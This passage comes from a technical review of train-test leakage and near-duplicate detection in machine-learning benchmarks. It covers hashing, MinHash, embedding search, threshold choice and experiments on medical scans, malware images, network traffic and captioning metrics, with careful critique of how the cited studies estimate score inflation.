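2. The networks may not have memorized individual images, because they saw each one only 12 times and with random alterations.
3. The task may be so easy, given the differences between sources, that memorization adds nothing.

Vangala and colleagues tested the first explanation with models that had not trained on these datasets, as Larson and Leach did for RVL-CDIP. They used CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. BiomedCLIP did better on the leaked images than on the clean ones (89.1% against 85.6%), but CLIP did much worse (86.5% against 96.6%). Because the two models gave opposite results, Vangala and colleagues report this control as a failure.

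They still conclude that memorization does not drive the results. Besides the stable score, they cite an analysis of which parts of an image influenced the networks' predictions. Areas outside the brain accounted for 29.1% of the influence in leaked images and 28.1% in clean ones. This is weak evidence, because a network could recognise a familiar scan from the brain itself.

The stable score is also weak evidence because most of the "clean" images still overlapped with the training set. Some were other slices of patients in the training set, and some were mirrored copies of training images. The correlation measure misses mirrored copies, but the networks had trained on randomly mirrored images and would probably treat a mirrored copy much like the original. Duong and colleagues linked 1,269 of the 1,600 test images to the training set through copies. Even if these include all 460 that Vangala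 and colleagues removed, at least 809 of the remaining 1,140, or 71%, still had a copy in training. The removal therefore lowered the leak rate from 79% to no lower than 71%, so a large change in the score was unlikely.

Only 87 test images had neither a copy nor another slice from the same patient in training, and they don't make a fair test set either. Fine-tuned networks got only 30% to 37% of them right, but 74 of the 87 show one tumour type, glioma, and come from a source that supplied none of the glioma training images. Some of them may also be mislabelled.

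Duong and colleagues had made a similar mistake in an earlier version of their study, when they compared leaked with clean test images and estimated that leakage added less than half a point to accuracy. They later trained the same models on two sets of folds. The first set kept only ordinary copies in the same fold, while the second also kept mirrored copies, rotated copies and slices from the same patient together. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower with the second set for all but one of the models. For the fine-tuned networks, it fell by 3.7 to 4.0 points on images that had a copy in the training folds of the first set, and by 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that shared only a patient with those folds. It did not clearly change on the rest. This pattern is good evidence that related training images had inflated the earlier scores.

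Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found an effect of similar size in the original figshare collection, which has no exact duplicates. Four networks had a balanced accuracy 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when slices from one patient could fall into different folds. Leakage can also hide overconfidence. For ResNet-50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3 points when folds shared patients and 3.2 points when they did not.

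Li and Oluwadare then kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients. This raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points in four comparisons, but only one increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Having the same patients in the training and test sets probably raises scores on this dataset, but the size of the increase varies a lot with the choice of test patients.

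A stable score after deduplication shows only that a trained model does about as well on the remaining test records as on the full set. A difference in difficulty between the two sets can cancel out the inflation. A stable score also doesn't reveal related records that the search missed, or shortcuts that work equally well on both sets. Vangala and colleagues are right that a stable score cannot show that a benchmark is sound, but for the same reasons it cannot rule out memorization. Ruling out memorization requires retraining the model without the related records, as in the E-Waste-Bench study.

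### When one metric hides the leak

A leak can also raise one measure of performance while leaving another unchanged. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) studied 3.6 million records of network traffic from internet-connected devices, most of them from 126 recordings. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method, to tell attacks from harmless traffic. They used three random splits and three group splits, which kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test set. Recall is the share of attack records that the model detects.

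| Information given to the model | Recall, group split | Recall, random split | Macro-F1, group split | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 80.6% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Same, without device addresses | 79.7% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Traffic behaviour only | 89.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

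Without device addresses, the random split raised recall by 14 points but left macro-F1 almost unchanged. With traffic behaviour alone, recall rose by 5 points but macro-F1 fell by 4, because the share of alarms that were real attacks dropped from 86.8% to 73.4%. A researcher who looked only at macro-F1 might conclude that the random split was harmless, or even that it was the stricter test.

With timestamps included, neither measure changed much. Each type of attack took place in its own period, so a record's time nearly determines its label under either split. As with the file properties of the brain scans, the score is stable because the shortcut works in both the training and test data.

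The exact differences are uncertain, since Roy and Minu compared the splits for only one model. Under the group split, the standard deviation of macro-F1 across the three runs was 6 to 8 points, except when the model had timestamps. The test sets may also have contained different mixtures of attacks.

A measure close to its maximum can also hide a leak. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a random forest had a detection rate of 100% for known attack types under a random split, and 99.5% when it was trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. For attack types left out of training, the rate fell from 76.2% to 69.6%.

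Even comparing a random split with a group split can miss a dependence if the records are grouped by the wrong attribute. Sharma and colleagues also studied a month of traffic from a national network. Macro-F1 was 0.781 under a random split, 0.780 when they grouped the records by day and 0.779 when they grouped them by user address, but it fell to 0.588 when they grouped them by server. The higher scores are inflated if the classifier will have to deal with servers it hasn't seen before.

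## How near-duplicates are found

A million records form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare in detail. Researchers therefore reduce each record to a short code or a list of numbers, use these to pick out pairs that might match, and compare only those pairs closely. The choice of code largely determines which near-duplicates a search will miss.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256 or MD5, turns any sequence of bytes into a short code. Identical sequences always get the same code, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. Researchers can find exact copies by computing the code of every record and looking for codes that occur more than once.

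Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that a small change in a file's metadata, compression or encoding completely changes its hash, even if the image looks the same. Li and Oluwadare therefore hashed the decoded pixels of their brain scans, along with the shape and number format of the pixel array, and left out labels and patient numbers.

Before training, Li and Oluwadare rescaled each slice so that its darkest pixel became 0 and its brightest 1. If someone had copied a slice and brightened every pixel by the same amount, the two would have different hashes before rescaling but give the networks the same input. Hashing the rescaled pixels would catch this copy. Rounding the values first also helps, because different software can produce slightly different last digits.

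### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. The simplest kind, the average hash, shrinks an image to a few pixels and writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the mean and 0 for the others. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. This example uses images of only nine pixels:

| Image | Pixel values, row by row | Mean | Code | Distance from original |
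|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 180 40 / 190 60 30 / 50 40 20 | 90 | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| Brightened copy | 230 210 70 / 220 90 60 / 80 70 50 | 120 | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| Copy with a white logo in one corner | 200 180 40 / 190 60 30 / 50 40 245 | 115 | 110 100 001 | 1 |
| Mirrored copy | 40 180 200 / 30 60 190 / 20 40 50 | 90 | 011 001 000 | 4 |

Brightened copies and copies with an added logo are easy to find, but a mirrored copy looks like a different image. An unrelated photograph would match the original if both were bright in the upper left.

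The widely used pHash works on wave patterns instead of pixels:

1. Shrink the image.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with a number for the strength of each.
3. Keep the 8 × 8 numbers for the coarsest patterns, which describe the broad layout.
4. Write 1 for each number above their mean and 0 for the others, which gives a code of 64 bits.

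Lobandi and colleagues count two hardware photographs as near-duplicates if at most 6 of the 64 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated images were independent coin flips, two of them would match this closely about once in 220 billion pairs. The 762,129 images in E-Waste-Bench form about 290 billion pairs, so there would be only one or two false matches.

But images of the same kind are far from independent. Chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout, so their hash codes share many bits. A commonly used hash with a threshold of 5 bits flagged 93% of the clean X-ray test set that Vangala and colleagues used as a control.

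Kirchhoff and colleagues shrink each three-dimensional scan to 16 × 16 × 16 points and compare each point with the median, which gives 4,096 bits. They use the median because researchers often cut off extreme brightness values. This can shift the mean considerably, but it usually doesn't change which points lie above the median.

The hash method counts two scans as duplicates if their hashes differ by at most 100 bits. In a check of 1,000 flagged pairs, 989 were real duplicates. The hash found only 56,051 of the 118,487 reported duplicate pairs. The rest came from searches adapted to particular datasets and from tracing overlaps by hand.

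### Copies in a satellite-image benchmark

In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023; later version at CVPR 2026), Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou used pHash to look for copies in three benchmarks for outlining buildings in aerial and satellite images. They counted two images as copies only if all 64 bits of their hashes matched. To find rotated and mirrored copies, they also hashed each image after three rotations and two flips.

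In one of the benchmarks, the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images (93%) had a match in the training set. Within the training set, 59% of the 280,741 images were duplicates, or 90% counting rotated and mirrored copies. The abstract says that nearly 90% had "identical copies", which is true only if rotated and mirrored images count as identical. Adimoolam and colleagues kept one image from each set of copies, then deleted the training images that matched a validation image. This left 15,392 training images, about 5% of the original set.

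The other two benchmarks had very few matches, and the ones shown in the paper were false. They were images of open water or grassland, or blank images with no data. Such images have so little structure that their codes can easily be the same.

Adimoolam and colleagues built a test set of 10,000 images to compare pHash with the average hash. It contained about 2,500 originals with two copies each and 2,499 images without copies. The copies were exact, rotated or mirrored.

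| Hash | Images wrongly flagged | Duplicates missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 0 | 2 | 100% | 99.97% |
| Average hash | 664 | 218 | 91.6% | 97.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the method flags. The comparison probably favours pHash. The originals came from a part of AICrowd without duplicates, and if that part was selected using pHash, no two originals could have the same pHash code. The test also had no cropped, recompressed or recoloured copies. On the real AICrowd data, the two hashes found nearly the same number of leaked validation images, 56,368 and 56,431.

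Adimoolam and colleagues also tested HiSup, a published model trained on AICrowd, separately on test images with and without an exact copy in the training set. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if the model finds most buildings, draws them accurately and rarely outlines anything else. HiSup scored 79.7 on the images it had seen and 65.4 on the others. Its score on the whole test set was 79.4, close to the higher figure, because more than nine in ten test images had a copy in the training set.

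They conclude that the model mainly memorizes images it has seen. The 14.3-point gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, but HiSup and another model, PolyWorld, also reproduced errors in the annotations. This is good evidence of memorization, because a model that had only learned what buildings look like would be less likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### Shared word runs

For text, a common measure is Broder's resemblance, also called Jaccard similarity. Two shortcuts, MinHash and banding, make it practical for large collections.

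MinHash uses a hash function that assigns a random-looking number to every run of words, and records the smallest number in each document. Each run in documents A and B combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum only if that run occurs in both, so the probability of this equals their Jaccard similarity J. With k different hash functions, the share of the k minima that match is an estimate of J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, uses runs of three words and 64 hash functions, so the standard error is about 0.06 for J = 0.5.

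Comparing these lists is fast, but as *LSHBloom* (2024) notes, the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of documents. Banding avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on an entire band. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) derives the probability of this for two documents with similarity s:

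1. They agree on all r numbers of a given band with probability s^r.
2. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
3. They disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They agree on at least one entire band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of four numbers. For s = 0.8, s^r is 0.41, so the probability of a miss is 0.59^16, or about 0.0002. The table compares this with 8 bands of eight numbers, which also use 64 hash functions:

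| Similarity s | Chance of a comparison, 16 bands of 4 | Chance of a comparison, 8 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 99.98% | 77.0% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

(*SomaliWeb v1* gives 98.4% for s = 0.8 and 63.2% for s = 0.5, but the formula gives the values above.)

The first setting sends many more unrelated pairs to the next step, which computes their exact similarity and rejects those below 0.8. It is better to let too many pairs through at this stage than too few, because extra pairs only take time to check, while a pair that banding misses is never compared. *SomaliWeb v1* started with 1,077,804 documents and found 82,679 groups of near-duplicates. Keeping one document from each group removed 113,896 documents, or 10.6%.

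The same threshold works badly for short texts. The questions "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" differ by one word, but that word appears in two of each question's six three-word runs. The questions share four of the eight distinct runs between them, so their similarity is only 0.5.

### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

Comparing embeddings can find copies whose pixels or words differ. Each test record is matched to the training records whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. For large datasets, Ramos and colleagues used Faiss, a software library that speeds up this search with an index. A single index gave poor results for LAION's 400 million images, so they built a separate index for every million.

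The neural network determines which kinds of alteration the search can handle. When Ramos and colleagues searched for the originals of their altered photographs, CLIP did well on cropped, resized and horizontally mirrored copies. Another network, DINOv2, did best on recoloured copies but poorly on cropped and rotated ones.

A tiny false-positive rate per pair doesn't guarantee that most matches are real. At the lower similarity threshold Ramos and colleagues used, 0.95, the rate was at most about 2 in 10 million pairs. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1.28 million training images form 64 billion pairs, so the same rate would give about 13,000 false matches. They found matches for only 1,680 validation images, so the real rate on ImageNet was probably lower.

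*FineVision* (2025), a collection of images and text for training models, also uses a threshold of 0.95, chosen by hand. Some charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above it, and some duplicate hand drawings scored just below it, so no single threshold classifies both correctly.

A second similarity measure can help identify false matches from embeddings. *Pixelis* (2026) first removes images whose pHash codes differ from a test image's by at most 8 bits, then searches the rest with embeddings. If an embedding match comes from a shared template or background, it keeps the image. It recognises these matches using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images.

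### Correlation and alignment

For scans of the same body part, fine differences matter more than the broad layout. Vangala and colleagues therefore used normalized cross-correlation. For two images with pixel values xᵢ and yᵢ and means x̄ and ȳ, it is

ρ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²).

If one image is a brighter or higher-contrast copy of the other, so that yᵢ = a × xᵢ + c with a > 0, then ρ is exactly 1. With only a few thousand images, one matrix multiplication can give ρ for all pairs.

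Unrelated scans also correlate strongly. Li and Oluwadare found correlations of up to 0.932 between full-size scans of different patients, so a threshold of 0.9 would have counted some of these pairs as copies. The median correlation between a test image and its closest training image was 0.919 in the Nickparvar brain scans and 0.900 in the clean X-rays, but only the brain scans had a second cluster of values close to 1, which are the duplicates.

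For proteins, the usual measure is sequence identity. A program aligns two chains of amino acids, inserting gaps where needed, and calculates the share of positions with the same amino acid. In this example, each letter is an amino acid:

| Protein | Aligned sequence |
|---|---|
| A | M K T A Y I A K |
| B | M K T A – I A K |

Seven of the eight positions agree, so the identity is 87.5%. If the program divides by the length of the shorter chain instead, the identity is 100%. An identity threshold therefore has to be stated with the formula used to calculate it. Proteins can also have the same structure and function when less than 30% of their sequence matches, so a sequence search misses distant relatives. This is one reason to compare structures too, as in the PDBbind study.

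### Setting the threshold

Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, show that a distance threshold can remove far too many images. They wanted to train on 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which the CIFAR datasets were drawn, so they first had to remove copies of the CIFAR test images. An earlier team had deleted every image within a Euclidean distance of 7.84 of any CIFAR-10 test image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That threshold allows a typical difference of 14% of the brightness range per pixel value. The rule removed 13.5 million images, although there were only 10,000 test images.

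Augustin and Hein checked a random sample and found almost no real duplicates. Many of the images were nearly uniform in colour, which makes them fairly close to many others. After plotting the distances and inspecting pairs, they lowered the threshold to 3.0. They removed pairs between 3.0 and 7.84 only if SSIM and another measure based on human vision both indicated a copy. This removed about 24,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100, and they could not find any remaining copies.

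If the number of matches hardly changes as the threshold varies, as in Nickparvar between 0.98 and 0.995, the matches are probably real copies. If it changes steeply, the records have no clear boundary between copies and lookalikes, and the leak rate depends heavily on the threshold.

**Inspecting pairs.** Pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset are of little use because almost none are duplicates. Kirchhoff and colleagues instead paired each sampled scan with its closest match and inspected pairs on both sides of the threshold. *Pixelis* also samples pairs after removal to estimate how many duplicates remain. If 300 randomly chosen pairs contain no duplicates, the true share could still be about 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3/n for n pairs).

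Researchers can check for false matches by running the search on images known to have no duplicates. Vangala and colleagues also had a control within Nickparvar, whose 400 test images without tumours do not come from figshare. None of them matched a figshare image, as expected. To check for missed duplicates, researchers can plant copies and see whether the search finds them, which also catches programming errors. Vangala and colleagues warn that the figshare files store pixels column by column, so a program that reads them row by row gets a transposed image that matches nothing.

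Counting the flagged pairs that have different labels gives a rough estimate of how many are false matches. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, 90% of random pairs have different labels, so if 9% of the flagged pairs do, about a tenth of the flagged pairs could be false matches. The true share may be higher, because false matches look alike and so tend to share a class. It may also be lower, because real copies can have different labels, as most of those in ImageNet do. In most of the malware datasets, near-duplicate pairs almost never had different labels, which suggests that the threshold there was strict enough.

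Even a careful search can miss duplicates. Barz and Denzler published a version of CIFAR-10 in which they replaced the 286 test images they found to have duplicates in the training set. Whitton (2025), in *Watertight Data Splits*, reports at least 192 more such images in that version. Whitton compares several measures, including pHash, SSIM and cross-correlation, and concludes that none finds all duplicates accurately.

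### From pairs to groups

A search produces a list of matching pairs, but a group split needs duplicate groups. The standard way to build them is an algorithm called union-find:

1. Put every record in a group of its own, with itself as the group's representative.
2. For each matching pair, look up the representatives of the two records.
3. If they differ, merge the two groups by making one representative point to the other.
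4. At the end, records with the same representative form a group.

Suppose five records have the matching pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 2–3. The first two pairs create the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the third merges them, and record 5 stays alone. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the final groups, so it is easy to combine the results of separate searches. For example, *SEDD* (2025), a system for deduplicating text, links matching documents separately for each MinHash band and then merges the results.

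A single false match between two groups merges them completely, so a few errors can join many unrelated records. If false matches occurred at random, random graph theory predicts that one giant group would form once records averaged more than one false match each. In a dataset of a million records, that takes an error rate of only about one in a million pairs. In practice, false matches are not random, but they can be worse, as with the product shots in E-Waste-Bench. It is therefore a good idea to inspect the largest groups before splitting the data.

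Lobandi and colleagues instead build each group around a central image. They go through the images in a fixed order, with originals before altered copies and larger images before smaller ones. Each image that has no group yet becomes a centre, and its group includes all other ungrouped images within 6 bits of it.

Grouping images within 6 bits of a centre keeps the groups compact, since two members can differ by at most 12 bits, but like Broder's faster method, it can separate near-duplicates. If one image is 6 bits from a centre and another is 7, they end up in different groups even if they differ by only one bit. Lobandi and colleagues report a leak rate of zero for their split, but they count a test image as leaked only if a member of its own group is in training, so near-duplicates from different groups could still be split between training and test.

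### Related records that look different

Lowering the threshold does not help when related records score no higher on similarity than unrelated ones. The two North Sea island questions that Lewis and colleagues found share few words, so MinHash would miss them at any useful threshold. An embedding might place them close together, but it might do the same with "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Who wrote Macbeth?", which have different answers. Lewis and colleagues had people judge such pairs.

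Slices of one patient's scan pose a similar problem. Li and Oluwadare's search found many neighbouring slices, but only a patient number reliably links slices that are far apart. If a dataset lacks these numbers, researchers may be able to recover some from the original source, as Vangala and colleagues did.

Sound recordings can fail to match even when they capture the same event. If two microphones record a steady 1,000-hertz tone and one receives it half a millisecond later, the peaks of one recording line up with the troughs of the other, and their correlation is −1. Comparing the recordings at different time shifts corrects for a simple delay. Echoes, background noise and a different microphone also change the waveform, so it is often better to compare which frequencies are loud at which times. Two recordings of one machine on different days may not match by any of these measures, although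 a model could still recognise the machine. To keep them on the same side of the train-test split, researchers need a record of which machine each one came from.

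## What removing duplicates does to scores and rankings

After finding the near-duplicates in a dataset, researchers can remove them, retrain their models and see how far the scores fall. The drop may not equal the inflation the duplicates caused, because removing records also shrinks the training set and changes the mix of classes in the test set.

Removing duplicates can greatly change a dataset's size and class mix. MaleVis is a benchmark of images made from 25 families of malicious programs and one class of legitimate software. When Larson and Leach kept one image from each duplicate group, the dataset shrank by 58%. In one of their splits, the legitimate class also rose from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set. On the official split, ResNet-50 correctly classified 97.1% of the malware images but only 64.5% of the legitimate ones. If those accuracies stayed the same, the new class mix alone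 would lower overall accuracy from 92.9% to 87.5%. The effect in Larson and Leach's experiment was probably smaller, because the official training set has unusually few legitimate programs.

### Ways to isolate the inflation

Researchers have tried several comparisons, which differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplicate the whole dataset, split it and retrain | Model and training method | Smaller training set, new class mix, easier or harder test records |
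| Score one trained model on leaked and clean test records | Model and training set | Leaked records may be easier or harder |
| Remove near-duplicates of test records from training and retrain | Test set | The training set also loses useful data |
| Do the same, and compare with a model that lost other, similar records | Test set, amount and kind of training data | The two sets of removed records may not match well |
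| Replace leaked test records with new ones | Training set | New records may be easier or harder |
| Add copies of test records to training | Test set and original training records | Planted copies may differ from real ones |

Sharma added exact copies of 20% of the test rows, with their labels, to the training sets of eight tabular datasets. This raised AUC by an average of 1.5 points across three methods. Random forests gained 2.6 points and logistic regression, a linear method, gained 0.7, which leaves about 1.4 for 5-NN. A 1-NN classifier would probably have gained more, since it would have classified every copied row correctly. The gains were largest, at 4.8 and 3.6 points, on the two datasets where AUC without copies was lowest (0.74 and 0.70). On several others, AUC was already above 0.98, so the copies could add almost nothing.

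Some experiments change two things at once. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) is about models that detect passwords and keys left in program code. In one of its scenarios, the models train mainly on samples that have duplicates and are tested on samples that have none. A low score could come from the lack of copies in the training data or from unique samples being harder.

### Fewer images or fewer copies

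Malware researchers often turn a program into an image by reading its bytes as shades of grey and arranging them in rows. Papers on the standard benchmarks for this method report accuracies of 97% to 99%. Larson and Leach searched ten of these benchmarks for near-duplicates, which they defined as images whose pHash codes differ in at most 4 of 64 bits. In the official split of MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an exact duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

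Another benchmark, MalNet-Tiny, already excluded repeated program files. But two files that differ only in a signature or version number can produce the same image, and 14.9% of the test images were still identical to a training image.

Larson and Leach then trained classifiers on seven of the benchmarks, using three kinds of split:

- The random split puts 80% of the images in the training set and 20% in the test set.
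- The deduplicated split keeps one image from each duplicate group before dividing them.
- The control split has the same test set as the deduplicated split. Its training set is as large as the deduplicated one, but they drew it at random from all the other images, copies included.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 with 95% confidence intervals. The last column compares leaked with clean test images under the random split, after reweighting the clean images to match the leaked images' mix of families. The leak rates are for the official splits of MalNet-Tiny, MaleVis and Dumpware10, and for random splits of AndroDex and Malimg.

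| Benchmark | Leak rate | Random split | Deduplicated split | Fall in points | Leaked minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 | 32.9 ± 4.5 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 | 20.8 ± 1.2 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 | 20.4 ± 12.9 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 | 14.4 ± 5.5 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 4.8 ± 1.8 |
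| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 5.6 |
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 5.6 ± 6.2 |

Accuracy clearly fell on the first five benchmarks, but the falls on Dumpware10 and Malimg are too small to distinguish from zero. A third of Malimg's test images leak, although Larson and Leach say that these two datasets had little or no leakage. Malimg's small fall is better explained by how easy the dataset is. ResNet-50 scores 99.1% on it without any duplicates, so copies can add less than one point. The leak rate alone therefore doesn't predict the inflation, but it sets an upper limit, because copies can't help on test records that have none.

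The control split was meant to show how much of the fall came from the smaller training set. On MaleVis, ResNet-50 scored only 85.2% with it, five points less than with the deduplicated split, so training-set size might seem to explain the whole fall. But the control's training set contains many copies and therefore fewer distinct images. It can also contain copies of test images. Larson and Leach recognised that it could not separate the two causes, and ran a better experiment:

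1. They kept the test set of the deduplicated split.
2. They removed every near-duplicate of a test image from the remaining images.
3. From the rest, they drew training sets of two kinds, one with a single image per duplicate group and one with random images, copies included.
4. They trained ResNet-50 on both kinds at four sizes, and also on all the remaining images.

None of these training sets contains a copy of a test image, so the experiment measures only the effect of copies of other training images. The sets with copies never gave significantly higher accuracy, and at the largest of the four sizes they gave lower accuracy on MaleVis (by 4.7 points), MalNet-Tiny (2.2) and MOTIF (2.2). Training on all the remaining images, 1.2 to 2.3 times as many as in the deduplicated training set, changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Larson and Leach cite a similar result from face recognition,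 where Dias and colleagues removed 15% of a training set as near-duplicates without reducing accuracy.

This rules out the smaller training set as the main cause, but the test sets also differed. To check the effect of the class mix, Larson and Leach used macro-F1, which gives every class the same weight. Macro-F1 fell on the same five benchmarks, by 4.3 to 15.1 points, though the figure for MaleVis is very imprecise (13.4 ± 11.2).

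Multiplying the accuracy gap between leaked and clean images by the leak rate also gives a rough estimate of the inflation, assuming the copies cause the whole gap. On the official splits of MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny, the gaps were 15.8 and 22.0 points, so the estimate is about 8 points for each. Retraining on deduplicated data lowered accuracy by 6.1 and 8.4 points. These two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement suggests that most of the fall is inflation.

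The size of the drop in accuracy depends on what counts as a near-duplicate. On MaleVis, accuracy fell by 3.7 points when only images with identical pHash codes counted, by 6.1 with a threshold of 4 bits and by 7.3 with 8 bits. Some of the larger drop at looser thresholds may come from removing images that are merely similar.

1-NN lost far more than ResNet-50 on these five benchmarks (16.8 to 33.8 points). LightGBM, which used only small thumbnails, also lost more, by 6.6 to 17.5 points. Larson and Leach conclude that the neural network does more than match textures. That is probably right, but the comparison puts 1-NN at a disadvantage. 1-NN searched for neighbours with the same pHash codes that Larson and Leach used to remove duplicates, so deduplication deleted exactly the neighbours it relied on.

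When a dataset is split by date, scores can fall for reasons other than the loss of duplicates. Larson and Leach trained ResNet-50 on MOTIF programs that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on later ones. It scored 20.6%, compared with 45.4% on random splits of the same size. The leak rate in the random splits was at most 18.4%, so copies can explain at most about 18 of the 25 points. The rest of the fall must have another cause, most likely differences in the later malware.

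### The same programs as images and as features

The malware benchmarks differ in their programs and labels as well as their images, so it is hard to tell where the duplicates come from. MOTIF allows a direct comparison because it provides each program's file and a list of 2,381 measured features. Larson and Leach turned the same files into images and found near-duplicates for 19.7% of the images but only 2.2% of the feature lists. Deduplication lowered the image classifier's accuracy by 10.5 points and did not lower the accuracy of the feature-based classifier.

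The features also gave higher scores than the images. In cross-validation with identical folds, LightGBM scored 73.9% on the features and ResNet-50 scored 63.6% on the images. Even 1-NN scored 69.0% on the features. The feature lists contain few near-duplicates, so this strong 1-NN score comes from ordinary similarity.

Larson and Leach conclude that turning the programs into images created the duplicates, but another of their measurements fits poorly with this. They compared the files behind each pair of images using TLSH, which gives files with similar bytes codes that are a small distance apart. The median distance was 1 for images with identical pHash codes and 4 for other near-duplicates, but 280 for other pairs from the same malware family. The files behind the matching images were therefore nearly identical too.

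The feature lists may be more sensitive to small differences between files. If so, removing the few near-duplicate lists would leave many closely related programs on both sides of the split, and the feature-based score could still be inflated even though it did not fall. The same doubt could apply to an earlier study of Android malware, mentioned by Larson and Leach, in which Zhao and colleagues also removed duplicate features and found that accuracy hardly changed.

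MaleX, another of the ten benchmarks, is better evidence that the choice of image matters. It provides each program as an ordinary byte image and as an image based on how often pairs of bytes occur. Exact copies exist for 13.3% of the byte images and 6.4% of the byte-pair images.

### A matched control for lost data

Removing near-duplicates only from the training set leaves the test set unchanged but also removes data the model could have learned from. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for this loss in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*. These metrics are models that predict how highly people would rate a caption for a given image. Researchers train them on human ratings and evaluate them with Kendall's τ. It is calculated from pairs of captions that people rated differently, and it rises with the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people did.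 Zhang and colleagues multiply τ by 100, so one point is 0.01.

Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of such ratings, share many images and captions. The Spica training set contains 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set. For 96.7% of the shared image–caption pairs, the average rating is also identical.

Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl, a metric whose creators had trained it on Spica. With the original training set, its τ on the Polaris test set was 61.3. They then removed every training sample whose image and caption also occur together in a test set, which was 13.7% of the data, and τ fell to 57.6. To find out how much of this fall was due to copies, they calculated

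I = (τ_original − τ_deduplicated on shared samples) − (τ_original − τ_deduplicated on unseen images).

When data was removed, Pearl's τ fell by 6.4 points on the shared samples (test samples with a copy in the original training set) and by 1.2 points on the unseen images (those that never appear in it). The difference between the two drops, I, was 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 6.4. If removing data simply made Pearl worse, τ should have fallen by a similar amount in both groups, and I should have been close to zero.

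For the matched control, they started from the original training set and removed the same number of samples, with similar rating counts and scores, but kept the copies of test samples. Pearl trained on this set kept its full advantage on the shared samples and had none on the unseen images, so the advantage came from the copies rather than from having more data.

If Pearl was memorizing the copies, it should have gained more from them with every pass over the training data, so Zhang and colleagues tested each model after every pass. On the shared samples, the gap between training with and without copies grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points, while all the results on the other samples stayed within half a point of one another. Some training runs stopped earlier than others, so the later figures are averages over fewer runs. But a general lack of data would hardly cause a growing gap on the very samples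 that the model trained with copies had seen. The inflation in a published score can therefore depend on when training stopped. Pearl's stopping point was nearly arbitrary, because the validation scores used to choose it differed by at most 0.5 points within a run.

Another metric, DENEB, gained only 0.3 points (I), with an interval that includes zero, even though its training set, Nebula, contains half of the Polaris test samples. This may be partly because Nebula stores one average rating per image–caption pair, so DENEB was trained on each shared pair once per pass. Spica stores every individual rating, so Pearl was trained on each shared pair 6.4 times per pass on average.

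To test this, Zhang and colleagues used cross-fitting, which measures the effect without deduplicating the data. They divided the images of a training set into five parts and trained five models, each without one part. For every sample, four models had then seen the image and one had not. The table shows how much higher τ was, on shared samples, for the models that had seen them:

| Model | Trained on Spica, tested on Polaris | Trained on Nebula, tested on Polaris | Trained on Polaris, tested on Nebula |
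|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Three-layer neural network | 8.4 | 3.2 | 21.4 |
| Polos (an earlier metric) | not tested | not tested | 10.9 |

The neural network gained far more from Spica's repeated copies than from Nebula's single ones. The linear model gained about the same from both, presumably because it cannot memorize individual samples well even when they are repeated. On unseen images, which served as a check, all differences were within 0.4 points of zero.

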